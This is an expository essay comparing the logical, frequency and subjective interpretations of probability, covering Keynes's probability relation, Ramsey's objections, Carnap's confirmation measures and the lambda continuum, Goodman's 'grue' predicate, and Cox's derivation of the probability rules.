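# Probability as Extended Logic, Compared with the Frequency and Personal-Belief Interpretations

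## Three meanings of probability and the rules they share

Probability theory is the mathematics of chance and uncertainty. It grew out of letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged about games of chance in seventeenth-century France, and in 1933 the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave it the axioms that most textbooks still use. Mathematicians largely agree on how to calculate with probabilities, but they disagree about what the numbers measure. The answer affects which questions can have a probability and how scientists should draw conclusions from data.

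The three interpretations of probability that have had the most followers define it as the degree to which some information supports a conclusion, the relative frequency of an outcome in a long run of trials, or how strongly a particular person believes something. Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2002, revised 2023) divides the interpretations in much the same way.

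On the logical reading, "this coin will land heads with probability 1/2" is a claim about how one proposition bears on another. The premise might be that the coin has two faces, that somebody is about to toss it, and that the speaker knows nothing that favours either face. The claim is that this premise supports "heads" exactly as strongly as "tails". The number depends on the premise and is not a property of the coin, so a person who has watched a slow-motion film of the toss rightly arrives at a different number. The economist John Maynard Keynes, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap held versions of this view. The physicist Edwin T. Jaynes held a closely related one, which he called "extended logic". *Probability Theory As Extended Logic*, a Washington University in St. Louis website devoted to Jaynes's work, explains the name on the grounds that probability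 theory generalises Aristotelian logic and reduces to ordinary deduction when hypotheses are simply true or false.

For a frequentist, the same sentence means that if the coin is tossed repeatedly under the same conditions, the share of heads will settle near 1/2. The next toss, taken alone, has no probability. The main proponents of this view are John Venn, Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises. Von Mises wrote in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* that the only aim of probability theory is to describe mass phenomena and repetitive events such as games of chance.

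To a subjectivist, a person who says that a coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads is describing their own confidence. They are as confident of heads as of tails and would take either side of an even bet. Someone else may be more confident of heads without being mistaken. The main limit on both is coherence, which means that each person's bets must not guarantee that person a loss. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed this view.

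People who hold the three interpretations can agree on every physical fact about a coin and still disagree about whether the probability of heads is 1/2. Suppose a coin is bent, and a person can feel the bend but has no idea which face it favours. Most holders of the logical view would still give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, because the person's information is the same for both faces. A frequentist would call that probability wrong, because the long-run share of heads is almost certainly not 1/2. For a subjectivist, 1/2 is right for anyone who would bet at even odds, but wrong for someone with a hunch about tails.

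In another physical interpretation, which Karl Popper did the most to develop, the probability of heads is a propensity, meaning a tendency of the whole tossing setup to produce heads.

### The shared rules

None of this stops the parties from calculating in the same way, at least where the number of possible outcomes is finite. Let A and B stand for events or for propositions; the rules do not change. Kolmogorov's axioms for the finite case are short:

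- P(A) is never less than 0.
- Whatever is certain has probability 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The last of these rules is additivity. Together these rules imply others. A and not-A exclude each other, and one of them must hold, so P(not A) = 1 − P(A), and no probability can exceed 1. If A and B can overlap, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). With a fair die, the probability of "odd or less than 4" is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6, which agrees with counting the faces 1, 2, 3 and 5.

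A further definition covers the probability of one thing in the light of another. The conditional probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

The probability that the die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Multiplying both sides by P(B) gives the product rule:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B).

If B makes no difference to the probability of A, the two are independent and the product rule simplifies to P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). For example, the probability that two fair dice both show a 1 is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. Some writers, including Popper, treat conditional probability as the basic notion. This suits the logical interpretation especially well, because a degree of support is always relative to a premise.

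Obeying Kolmogorov's axioms is not enough to make a quantity a probability. Length, area and mass also satisfy them once rescaled so that the total is 1, and nobody thinks they are probabilities. Supporters of the different interpretations also dispute whether additivity should extend to infinitely many alternatives at once. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, rejects the idea of a common calculus, arguing that each conception's rules should come from the structure of its own subject matter. Humphreys's best-known case concerns propensities. A sick patient may have a tendency to test positive, but it makes little sense to speak of the tendency of a positive test to have come from a sick patient, although the ordinary rules assign a number to that too. This difficulty does not arise for finite frequencies, coherent beliefs or degrees of support.

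### Bayes' theorem

That backward step, from a result to what lay behind it, takes two lines to derive. Let H be a hypothesis and D some data. The product rule gives the probability that both hold, in either order:

P(H and D) = P(D) × P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H).

Divide by P(D), and the result is Bayes' theorem, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes:

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D).

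P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone takes the data into account. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, viewed as a function of the hypothesis. P(H | D) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. P(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood for H and each of its rivals.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1902; the English translation of an essay that began as a lecture in 1795) imagined an urn with two balls, each white or black. Somebody draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. What is the probability that a third draw will also be white?

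The urn cannot hold two black balls. The probability of drawing white twice is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if it holds one ball of each colour, and 1 if both balls are white. Laplace took the possible contents to be equally probable beforehand, so the posterior probabilities are in the ratio 1/4 to 1, or 1/5 for the mixed urn and 4/5 for the white one. The probability that the third draw is white is therefore 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10.

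Suppose instead that the person who filled the urn tossed a fair coin for each ball and put in a white one for heads and a black one for tails. A mixed urn can then come about in two ways and an all-white urn in only one.

| Contents of the urn | Likelihood of two white draws | Prior, contents equally probable | Posterior | Prior, coin tossed for each ball | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
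| Two white | 1 | 1/3 | 4/5 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| One of each | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Two black | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

With the new priors, the probability of a third white ball is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Both calculations use the same draws and likelihoods, and both follow the rules exactly.

### Where the first numbers come from

The rules let us calculate new probabilities from given ones, but they don't supply the starting values, except 1 for what is certain and 0 for what is impossible. Hájek remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that deductive logic has the same limit, because we can't learn from logic alone which sentences are true, apart from tautologies and contradictions.

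The three views differ over the prior probabilities. Suppose that nobody knows how the urn came to hold its two balls. A holder of the logical view will have to decide whether the bare information "two balls, each white or black" supports equal priors for the three possible mixtures or for the four ways of colouring two balls. A frequentist will ask how often the process that fills such urns produces each mixture. If there is only this one urn, its contents have no prior probability, and Bayes' theorem cannot be applied to them. A subjectivist will use their own degrees of belief as priors and accept that other people may use different ones.

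Laplace's own answer is now called the classical definition of probability. It divides the number of cases favourable to an event by the total number of cases, where all the cases are equally possible. Two coin tosses have four such cases (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads, tails-tails), and three of them include heads, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4. Laplace's older contemporary Jean d'Alembert had argued that the game is over if the first toss gives heads, which leaves only three cases (heads at once, tails then heads, and tails twice). Two of these are favourable, so he got 2/3. Laplace replied that the three cases are not equally possible, since heads at once has probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/4.

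The reply is correct, but Laplace has used probabilities to decide which cases to count. In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré generalised this objection using the probability of getting at least one 6 with two dice. There are 36 ordered results, 11 of which contain a 6, which gives 11/36. But we could equally well list the 21 unordered combinations, 6 of which contain a 6, and get 6/21. The definition as first stated gives no reason to prefer either list. We have to add that the cases must be equally probable, so Poincaré concluded that we must "define the probable by the probable".

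Laplace's defenders can point out that his essay calls cases equally possible when "we may be equally undecided about" them, and that indecision is a state of knowledge one might recognise before assigning any numbers. In his example, one of three urns holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. For someone who knows only this, a ball from the third urn is black with probability 1/3. The probability is 1/2 for someone who learns that the first urn holds white balls, and 1 for someone who knows that the first two both do. Keynes later gave the name "principle of indifference" to the rule that alternatives get equal probability when the information does not distinguish them.

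Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that this breaks the circle. Either we have no evidence about the cases, which almost never happens (everyone knows a good deal about coins, for example), or we have evidence that bears equally on each. The obvious way to define "bears equally" is that each case has the same probability given the evidence.

The objection seems decisive against Laplace's classical formula as a definition of probability, because someone who did not already have the concept could not acquire it from the formula. The objection is much weaker against the formula as a method. Someone who understands probability in another way, for instance as a degree of support, can hold without circularity that equal information calls for equal probabilities, and can then count cases.

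The method doesn't settle which cases to count, and physics shows that the right list can depend on the objects involved. For real dice, it is the 36 ordered results. Photons follow Bose-Einstein statistics, which give equal weight to the unordered arrangements, so two photons spread over six states would match Poincaré's second count, 6/21. No one could have worked that out by reasoning alone. A defender of the logical view can answer that facts about photons belong in the premise like any other information, though the probabilities then depend less on indifference. Biased coins pose a simpler problem. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, it is hard to identify ten equally possible cases of which six are favourable.

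### Three questions

Laplace's formula is a problem partly because it is used to answer three questions at once: what a probability is, why it obeys the rules, and where its value comes from. These are better asked separately.

| | What it is | Why it obeys the rules | Where its value comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical probability and extended logic | Degree of support that information gives a conclusion | Demands on consistent reasoning | Symmetries and other features of the information |
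| Frequentism | Relative frequency in a long run of trials | Arithmetic of counting | Observed trials |
| Subjectivism | One person's degree of belief | Coherence | The person's judgement, revised in the light of data |

The rules are easiest to justify under the frequency interpretation. If a die shows 1 in 170 of 1,000 throws, 3 in 160 and 5 in 165, then it shows an odd number in 495. The frequencies add up (0.170 + 0.160 + 0.165 = 0.495) because the counts do. The other two interpretations need an argument for the rules, since it is not obvious that degrees of belief or support should behave like counts.

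Someone can accept one answer in a row without accepting the others. Ramsey held that a probability is a degree of belief, but he used frequencies to judge which degree is best. For someone who habitually distrusts yellow toadstools, the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Objective Bayesians also speak of degrees of belief, but they think the available information fixes the values, wholly or nearly so, which brings them close to the logical interpretation. In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes presents the product and sum rules first and deals with numerical values in a separate step.

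## Partial entailment: Keynes's relation and Carnap's measures

Keynes and Carnap used deductive logic as a model to explain how information fixes a probability. "Every raven is black" entails that the next raven will be black. "Nearly every raven is black" does not entail this, but supports it strongly. They held that the support is as much a matter of logic as the entailment, and that a probability measures how far a premise goes towards entailing a conclusion. Philosophers had suggested similar ideas before, but Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, credits Keynes with the first clear and systematic defence of them.

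### Keynes's relation

Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, wrote a/h for the probability that the premises h give to the conclusion a. He thought that calling a proposition "probable" without naming the premises was as useless as calling a number "equal" without saying to what. He compared probability with distance. A town is three miles away only relative to some starting point, and it is still three miles from that point after a traveller arrives. Similarly, an opinion that was probable on yesterday's evidence is still probable relative to that evidence, even if today's evidence refutes it.

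Keynes held that different people know different facts, but once the facts are given, the probability "has been fixed objectively, and is independent of our opinion". He thought the relation between Darwin's evidence and Darwin's theory was as real as the relation between the premises and conclusion of a syllogism.

Unlike entailment, support can vanish when we add premises. If h entails a, then h together with any further premise still entails a. But "nearly every raven is black" stops supporting "the next raven will be black" once we add that the next raven is an albino.

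Keynes did not define the relation, because he thought that nobody could analyse it into simpler ideas. He thought we have to recognise it by direct judgement. He also denied that it always has a numerical value, and one of his examples is a lawsuit, Chaplin v. Hicks (1911). The *Daily Express* had run a beauty contest in which readers in each district voted on photographs. Seymour Hicks was to meet the 50 women with the most votes and choose 12 prizewinners. One of the 50, who had come first in her district, did not get a fair opportunity to attend, and she sued for the value of her lost chance. The jury awarded £100, and an appeal judge reasoned that her chance was about one in four. Keynes pointed out that this left out relevant evidence. There were fewer than 50 districts, so coming first in one improved her position, and Hicks had tastes of his own. The judge got a number only by ignoring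 these facts, because nobody could say how much either one changed the odds.

Sometimes we cannot even say which of two probabilities is greater. Suppose the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes thought that on some such occasions rain is neither more likely than not, less likely than not, nor exactly as likely as not, and that we may as well decide on a whim whether to take the umbrella. He thought the closest parallel was similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather is more like one in blue morocco than one in blue calf. But there may be no answer to whether it is more like one in blue morocco or one in red calf.

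Keynes therefore pictured probabilities as points on several paths that all run from impossibility to certainty and sometimes cross. One probability is greater than another if we can reach it from the other by moving only towards certainty. Only the probabilities on one path have numerical values, and to place a probability on that path we need a set of equally probable alternatives, such as the faces of a die.

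Keynes also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the evidence, meaning the total amount of relevant evidence for and against it. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds to the weight. In his metaphor, probability measures the difference between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence, and weight measures their sum.

Suppose we know that half the balls in one urn are white, and we know nothing about the proportion in a second urn. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both, but the weight of the evidence is greater for the first. If we then draw ten white balls in a row from each urn, putting the ball back every time, the probability stays at 1/2 for the first urn but should rise for the second. Keynes was unsure how much practical use the idea of weight had. It seems wise to collect more evidence before acting,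 but he could find no principle that tells us when to stop.

### Ramsey's objection

Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, his review of the book, objected first to the scope of the relation. Keynes assumed that it holds between any two propositions that are not self-contradictory, which would include "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". Ramsey thought that no probability relates these two, because a logical relation requires some connection between the propositions. He also suspected that Keynes believed some probabilities have no numerical value only because people cannot always work it out. He compared Keynes to a surveyor who could not see whether a mountain in the mist was taller than the others, and so gave it a "non-numerical height".

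Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, went further and doubted that Keynes's relations exist. Keynes had said that we can perceive some of them. Ramsey answered, "I do not perceive them", and suspected that nobody else does, since people agree so little about which relation holds between two given propositions. Yet they agree on general laws such as the product rule. Ramsey found this as strange as if everyone knew the laws of geometry but nobody could tell whether a particular object was round or square.

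People also agree that a coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads, but the premise of that judgement is everything we know about coins and tossing, which nobody can state exactly. If probability were a logical relation, it should be easiest to see between very simple propositions. Yet Ramsey thought that nobody pretends to be sure of the probability of "That is blue" given "This is red".

Keynes could say that in such cases the relation exists but has no number. Ramsey replied that anyone who believes in induction must accept that, given a billion round red things, the next round thing has a numerical probability of being red. If a few instances give no number, then one must suddenly appear at some point, "say after 233 instances". Ramsey's own method was to imagine knowing only one proposition and guess how confident he would then be of the other. This estimates a degree of belief, which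 he proposed to measure by bets.

Keynes later partly conceded to Ramsey, writing "So far I yield to Ramsey". *Keynes on Ramsey on Probability* (2014), a blog post, quotes and discusses the passage. Readers still disagree about whether Keynes was abandoning the whole logical theory or only part of it.

### Replies to Ramsey

Franklin (2001), in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, thinks that Ramsey exaggerated the disagreement. It would be hard to find anyone who thinks that "the vast majority of trains arrive at their destination" counts against "this train will arrive at its destination". In some cases the probability has an exact value. If Tex is a Texan and 90 per cent of Texans are rich, then on that information alone the probability that Tex is rich is 0.9. Franklin adds that subjectivists have no reason to choose this number. They could reply that it follows for anyone whose opinions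 treat all Texans alike, but subjectivism does not require this.

Franklin agrees with Ramsey against Keynes about unconnected propositions. He holds that no number is the probability that the moon is made of green cheese, given that the CIA murdered Marilyn Monroe. For "This is red" and "That is blue", the evidence has so little weight that we should not expect a precise value. Franklin points out that deductive logic also has awkward simple cases. "This is red" and "This is blue" seem to exclude each other, but it is not clear whether they do so by strict logic.

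Franklin sees no real difference between Ramsey's method and Keynes's. He argues that if someone imagines knowing only one proposition and finds that they are absolutely confident of another, they have perceived that the first entails the second. This doesn't seem to follow, because people can be absolutely confident by mistake. Still, Ramsey said that he might correct his guess by asking what a wise person would think, which brings back a standard outside his own opinions.

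Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, gives an example that meets Ramsey's demand for a fully stated premise. A coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, and somebody is about to toss it. Given this and nothing else, the inductive probability of heads is plausibly 1/2, although the physical probability is either 0 or 1. Maher agrees with Keynes that many inductive probabilities have no numerical value and that some are not comparable. He attributes this to the vagueness common in the concepts of ordinary language.

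In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson defends a related notion, evidential probability, which is the probability of a hypothesis given everything a person knows. He gives no method for calculating it. He compares it with possibility, another vague notion that we can't define by the form of sentences but have no good reason to give up.

The replies are most convincing where the premise already contains a proportion or a symmetry, as it does for Tex and for Maher's coin. They do much less to show that Darwin's evidence gives his theory a particular degree of support. A defender of the logical view needs a general way to derive degrees of support from premises to show that.

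### Carnap's construction

Carnap spent about thirty years trying to provide a measure of partial entailment. He did not mean it to replace frequencies. *On Inductive Logic* (1945) distinguishes "probability₁", the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, from "probability₂", a relative frequency in the long run. Both concepts are important for science, and Carnap thought the quarrel over which is the right one "futile".

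A given language can describe a certain set of possible states of the world. A premise e entails a hypothesis h if h is true in every state in which e is true. If h is true in only some of those states, e partially entails h. To measure the share of those states in which h is true, we have to give each state a weight.

Suppose a language has one predicate, F (say, "is black"), and names for three individuals, a, b and c. A complete description settles whether each individual is F, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them, which Carnap called state-descriptions. If we group these by how many individuals are F (three, two, one or none), we get four possibilities, which he called structure-descriptions.

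| a | b | c | Number of Fs | Equal weights | m* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | F | F | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| F | F | not F | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| F | not F | F | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| not F | F | F | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| F | not F | not F | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| not F | F | not F | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| not F | not F | F | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| not F | not F | not F | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The last two columns give two ways of distributing a total weight of 1. In the first, every state-description gets the same weight. In the second, which Carnap called m*, every structure-description gets 1/4, and the state-descriptions within it share this equally. The weight of any other sentence, m(e), is the sum of the weights of the states in which it is true. The degree to which e confirms h is then

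c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e),

which has the same form as the definition of conditional probability.

Suppose we see that a is F and want the probability that c is F. With equal weights, "a is F" is true in four states, which together weigh 4/8. In two of them c is also F, and these weigh 2/8. The probability is therefore 2/8 divided by 4/8, or 1/2, the same as before we looked. If we then see that b is F too, the probability is 1/8 divided by 2/8, which is still 1/2.

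With m*, the states in which a is F weigh 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2, and those in which a and c are both F weigh 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. The probability that c is F, given that a is F, is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. If b is F as well, it rises to 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4. The first F raises the probability because m* gives extra weight to the two states in which all the individuals are alike, and the first F rules out the one in which none of them is F.

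The two priors for Laplace's urn with two balls differ in the same way. Treating the possible contents as equally probable amounts to using m* for two individuals, and tossing a coin for each ball amounts to giving every state description equal weight.

Carnap rejected equal weights because they make learning impossible. Under them, if we have observed 100 individuals, the probability that the next one is F is 1/2, whether all 100 were F or none were. He thought Wittgenstein had probably meant this measure in the *Tractatus*, without working out its consequences. Kevin Van Horn has since defended equal weights, arguing that what we learn has to come from information in the premise.

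Carnap's measure m* gives equal weight to states that differ only in which individuals are F, and equal weight to each structure. He found "good and even compelling reasons" for the first choice, since logic should not discriminate between individuals. He did not claim such reasons for the second, and admitted that only its consequences could justify it. He therefore had to choose the measure by judging which predictions are reasonable. Keynes's theory also relied on direct judgement, but Carnap needs it only once, for this choice.

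### How fast to learn

Carnap later treated his first measure as one of a family. Suppose that the language sorts individuals into k kinds, and that each individual belongs to exactly one of them. We have observed s individuals, of which s_j were of kind j. The probability that the next individual is of kind j is

(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ),

where λ (lambda) is a number that we have to choose. The formula is a weighted average of the observed frequency, s_j/s, and the starting value, 1/k. It works as if we had already seen λ individuals, spread evenly over the kinds, before making any real observations.

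Carnap derived a slightly more general version of the formula from a few requirements. Exchanging the names of individuals must not change a probability. Seeing an individual of some kind must make that kind more probable for the next one. And the probability of a kind must depend only on how many individuals we have seen and how many were of that kind. The last requirement is open to question, because it makes an orange object no better evidence for a red one than a blue object is. Carnap meant it to apply only where such similarities don't matter.

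With two kinds and λ = 2, the formula becomes (s_j + 1)/(s + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The table below gives the probability that the next individual is F after three sets of observations, again with two kinds.

| λ | After 1 F in 1 | After 8 Fs in 10 | After 800 Fs in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.799 |
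| 10 | 0.545 | 0.650 | 0.797 |
| Infinite | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If λ is 0, a single black raven makes us certain that the next one will be black. If λ is infinite, observations never change the probability that the next raven will be black. The values in between give quite different probabilities after one observation, but nearly the same ones after a thousand.

Keynes thought it absurd that, by the rule of succession, a single instance makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of a generalisation, though strictly the rule gives those odds only for the next instance. Franklin answers that almost any rule would look ridiculous for very small samples, yet people still have to act on them. His example is a Talmudic discussion of a mother whose first two sons have died after circumcision. One ruling forbids her to circumcise a third son, and another allows the third but forbids a fourth. Franklin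 argues that a frequentist has no long run of cases to rely on here, and that a subjectivist's free choice of prior would settle the matter arbitrarily.

After trying different values of λ in many examples, Carnap concluded that λ should not be much less than 1 or much greater than 2. Hájek objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that any particular setting is arbitrary, which undermines Carnap's claim to have found a logical notion of probability.

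Maher argues for λ = 2. If each individual has the same unknown physical probability of being F, and our starting value for F is 1/2, Maher finds it natural to spread our uncertainty about that physical probability evenly from 0 to 1. This gives the rule of succession, which is the case λ = 2.

This replaces the choice of λ with a choice of how to spread our uncertainty over the physical probabilities. An even spread is an application of the principle of indifference, and other spreads are possible. With two kinds, Jeffreys's general rule for choosing priors gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and leads to λ = 1. With three kinds, an even spread over all the possible combinations of their physical probabilities gives λ = 3.

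Maher also replies that Carnap's function would be logical even if λ were arbitrary, because its definition fixes every value without reference to contingent facts. That is true, but it is equally true for λ = 17 or for the measure that rules out learning from experience. Keynes made the stronger claim that there is only one correct degree of support. To defend that, Maher has to rely on the claim that λ = 2 best matches a concept of probability we already have.

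### Universal laws

A different problem arises for every finite λ above 0. If there are infinitely many individuals, "everything is F" has probability 0, and no amount of favourable evidence can raise it. With two kinds and λ = 2, for example, the probability before any observations that the first three individuals are all F is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. For n individuals it is 1/(n + 1), which approaches 0 as n grows.

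If we have seen 1,000 individuals and all were F, the probability that the next one is F is 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999. The probability that the next thousand are all F is about 0.5, and for the next million it is about 0.001. Carnap answered that we can do without the probability of the law that all individuals are F. An engineer who relies on a law to build a bridge needs it to hold only for that bridge, not for every object in an infinite universe.

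This is a reasonable account of engineering. It fits theoretical science less well, because physicists seem to regard some universal laws as better supported than others, and Carnap's measures give them all probability zero. Franklin calls the zero "wrong a priori" and blames Carnap's fixation on syntax. Maher does not think the problem is fundamental, because Carnap's measures can be modified in several known ways so that laws can have positive probability.

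### Dependence on the language

Keynes's relation was supposed to hold between two propositions, whatever else anyone might be able to express. Carnap's first measure does not have this property. A language with one predicate distinguishes two kinds of individual, F and not F. A second predicate, G, makes four kinds, two of which are F. If w is the number of kinds that count as F, then m* gives the next individual a probability of

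(s_F + w) / (s + k)

of being F, where s_F is the number of Fs seen so far. After a single F, this is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3 in the first language. In the second it is (1 + 2)/(1 + 4) = 3/5, although neither the evidence nor the hypothesis mentions G. A third predicate lowers the value to 5/9.

Carnap did not think relativity to a language was a fault in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes his inductive rules as part of a linguistic framework, continuous with its deductive rules, and he thought people are free to choose their frameworks. But this replaces Keynes's single relation with a different one for each framework.

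Maher replies that the objection does not apply to Carnap's last system, which was published after his death in 1970. In that system, the formula's properties all belong to one "modality", such as colour or shape. Each kind's starting value is the share of the modality that it occupies, instead of 1/k. Suppose we represent colours as points in a cube whose axes are red, green and blue. If the region we call red fills a twentieth of the cube, red starts at 1/20. Dividing the other colours more finely does not change the probability of red, and Carnap arranged the system so that adding other modalities would not either.

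This is an improvement, but a space of colours can be drawn in several ways, and red takes up a different share of each. Maher thinks that any natural representation will come close enough to our vague starting judgement, and that if one does not, we should look for another.

### Goodman's predicates

The philosopher Nelson Goodman produced a harder case. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a time t if they are green, and to things not examined before t if they are blue. If we examine 100 emeralds before t and all are green, then all are also grue.

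The rule of succession gives a probability of 101/102 that the next emerald is green, and the same probability that it is grue. But if nobody examines that emerald until after t, it is grue only if it is blue, so the rule makes both green and blue almost certain. The rule therefore cannot be used for every predicate. Somebody has to choose the suitable ones, and the observations do not help, because they fit "green" and "grue" equally well.

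Carnap excluded Goodman's predicate "grue" because it mixes two modalities, colour and time. Maher defends this against Hájek, who wrote that Goodman's example strongly suggests that a "purely syntactic approach" such as Carnap's is doomed. In Carnap's last system, probabilities hold between propositions, and the meanings of the predicates matter. Maher concedes that Carnap never defined "modality" exactly, but thinks Carnap's examples are enough for "readers of good will".

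Franklin welcomes the role of meaning. If an expedition found someone 4.99 metres tall, every human we know of would still fit the generalisation that all humans are less than 5 metres tall, but the generalisation would almost certainly be false, because we know that height varies continuously. Franklin concludes that "green", "grue" and "less than 5 metres tall" differ in logical structure, and that we should not expect one rule to suit them all.

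These replies rescue Carnap's formula from contradiction, but they also change what the programme can claim. In Carnap's early system, anyone could calculate probabilities from the form of the sentences, whereas the later one requires someone to judge first which properties are fit for induction. A subjectivist can make the same judgement and call it part of their prior, so Goodman's example gives no reason to prefer the logical view unless logic itself can explain why green is better suited to induction than grue.

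### Present-day defenders

Maher grants that Carnap's finished systems cover only very simple situations, with no relations between individuals, no continuous quantities and no rich background knowledge. He thinks Bayesian statisticians have already gone further, and he would interpret their models as attempts to make logical probabilities precise. Most philosophers who use such models interpret them differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, today's most popular theory of confirmation is largely Carnap's, with fair betting ratios in place of logical probabilities.

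Franklin wrote in 2001 that logical probabilists had "almost disappeared from the face of the earth". Franklin, Maher and Timothy Williamson are among the few who have since argued for the logical interpretation or something close to it. Objective Bayesians are a larger group, but some of them reject the logical label. Jon Williamson has tried to distance objective Bayesianism from the logical interpretation, while *On the proximity of the logical and 'Objective Bayesian' interpretations of probability* (2008) argues that the two are very similar. Franklin credits Jaynes and the statisticians and physicists who use maximum entropy with keeping the tradition going.

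## Cox's theorem: deriving the rules from demands on reasoning

Carnap's degrees of confirmation obey the rules of probability because he built them by adding weights, but this does not explain why support should behave like weight. In 1946 the American physicist Richard Threlkeld Cox offered an explanation that uses neither frequencies nor bets. He wanted to "derive the rules of probability from two quite primitive notions", as the computer scientist Joseph Halpern quotes him in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999). Both notions were meant to appeal to common sense and to be independent of the idea of an ensemble, a large collection of similar cases.

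The two notions concern the words "not" and "and". Call the degree to which some information supports A the plausibility of A, and assume nothing yet about how plausibilities combine. Cox's starting points were these:

- A plausibility is a real number, and a more plausible proposition gets a larger number.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A. If A has plausibility x, "not A" has plausibility S(x).
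- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. If these are x and y, "A and B" has plausibility F(x, y).

S and F can be any functions at this stage. Cox argued that if they meet certain smoothness conditions, every system of this kind is probability theory, possibly on a different scale.

Jaynes bases much of *Probability Theory* on the theorem, which he presents as the design of an imaginary robot that reasons from incomplete information. He calls his requirements for the robot "desiderata" because they state goals and do not claim that anything is true. The first is that real numbers represent degrees of plausibility. The second is that the robot's reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense, so that if B becomes more plausible and A given B stays the same, "A and B" does not become less plausible. The third is consistency,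 which has three parts. If the robot can reach a conclusion in several ways, they must all give the same result. It must also use all the relevant evidence it has, and assign the same plausibilities whenever its state of knowledge is the same. The derivation of the rules uses only the first of these three kinds of consistency.

The separate plausibilities of A and B do not determine the plausibility of "A and B", so F takes the plausibility of A given B as an input. In Jaynes's example, a stranger could easily have blue eyes or black hair, and nobody would be surprised to find both together. A stranger could also easily have a blue left eye or a brown right eye, but hardly anyone has one of each.

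Jaynes credits the engineer Myron Tribus with showing that every other choice of inputs violates common sense in some extreme case. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, re-examined the cases and found no completely compelling reason to reject three of the alternatives, each of which adds something to Cox's two inputs. He keeps Cox's choice because it is the simplest.

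### Three propositions in two groupings

Take three propositions, and let x be the plausibility of C, y that of B given C, and z that of A given both. We can find the plausibility of "A and B and C" in two ways. We can first combine C with B, which gives F(x, y), and then bring in A. Or we can first combine B with A, still given C, which gives F(y, z), and then combine the result with C. The proposition is the same either way, so consistency requires

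F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Suppose an urn holds four white balls and two black ones, and we draw three without replacement. The first is white with probability 2/3, the second with probability 3/5 if the first was, and the third with probability 1/2 if the first two were. Multiplying these gives 1/5 for three white balls, whichever pair we multiply first. If F, the rule for combining plausibilities, averaged its two inputs instead, combining the first pair first would give 17/30 and combining the last pair first would give 73/120. Averaging is therefore ruled out, because the result must not depend on the grouping.

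The equation rules out much more than averaging. If F is continuous and strictly increasing in both inputs, there is a continuous, increasing function w such that

w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y).

In other words, F is multiplication once we relabel the plausibilities. To see roughly why, suppose we combine a plausibility a, which is neither certainty nor impossibility, with itself, then combine the result with a again, and so on. Because the grouping makes no difference, the outcome depends only on how many copies of a we used. We label one copy 1/2, two copies 1/4, three copies 1/8, and so on. Combining two copies with three gives five, and multiplying their labels gives 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is the label for five copies. Since F is continuous, there is also a plausibility b that gives a when combined with itself, and we label it √(1/2). Repeating this step and combining the results gives labels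 as close together as we like, and continuity determines the labels in between.

Cox's proof used calculus and assumed that F is twice differentiable. The mathematician János Aczél later gave a proof that does not need this assumption, which takes up eleven pages of his book on functional equations.

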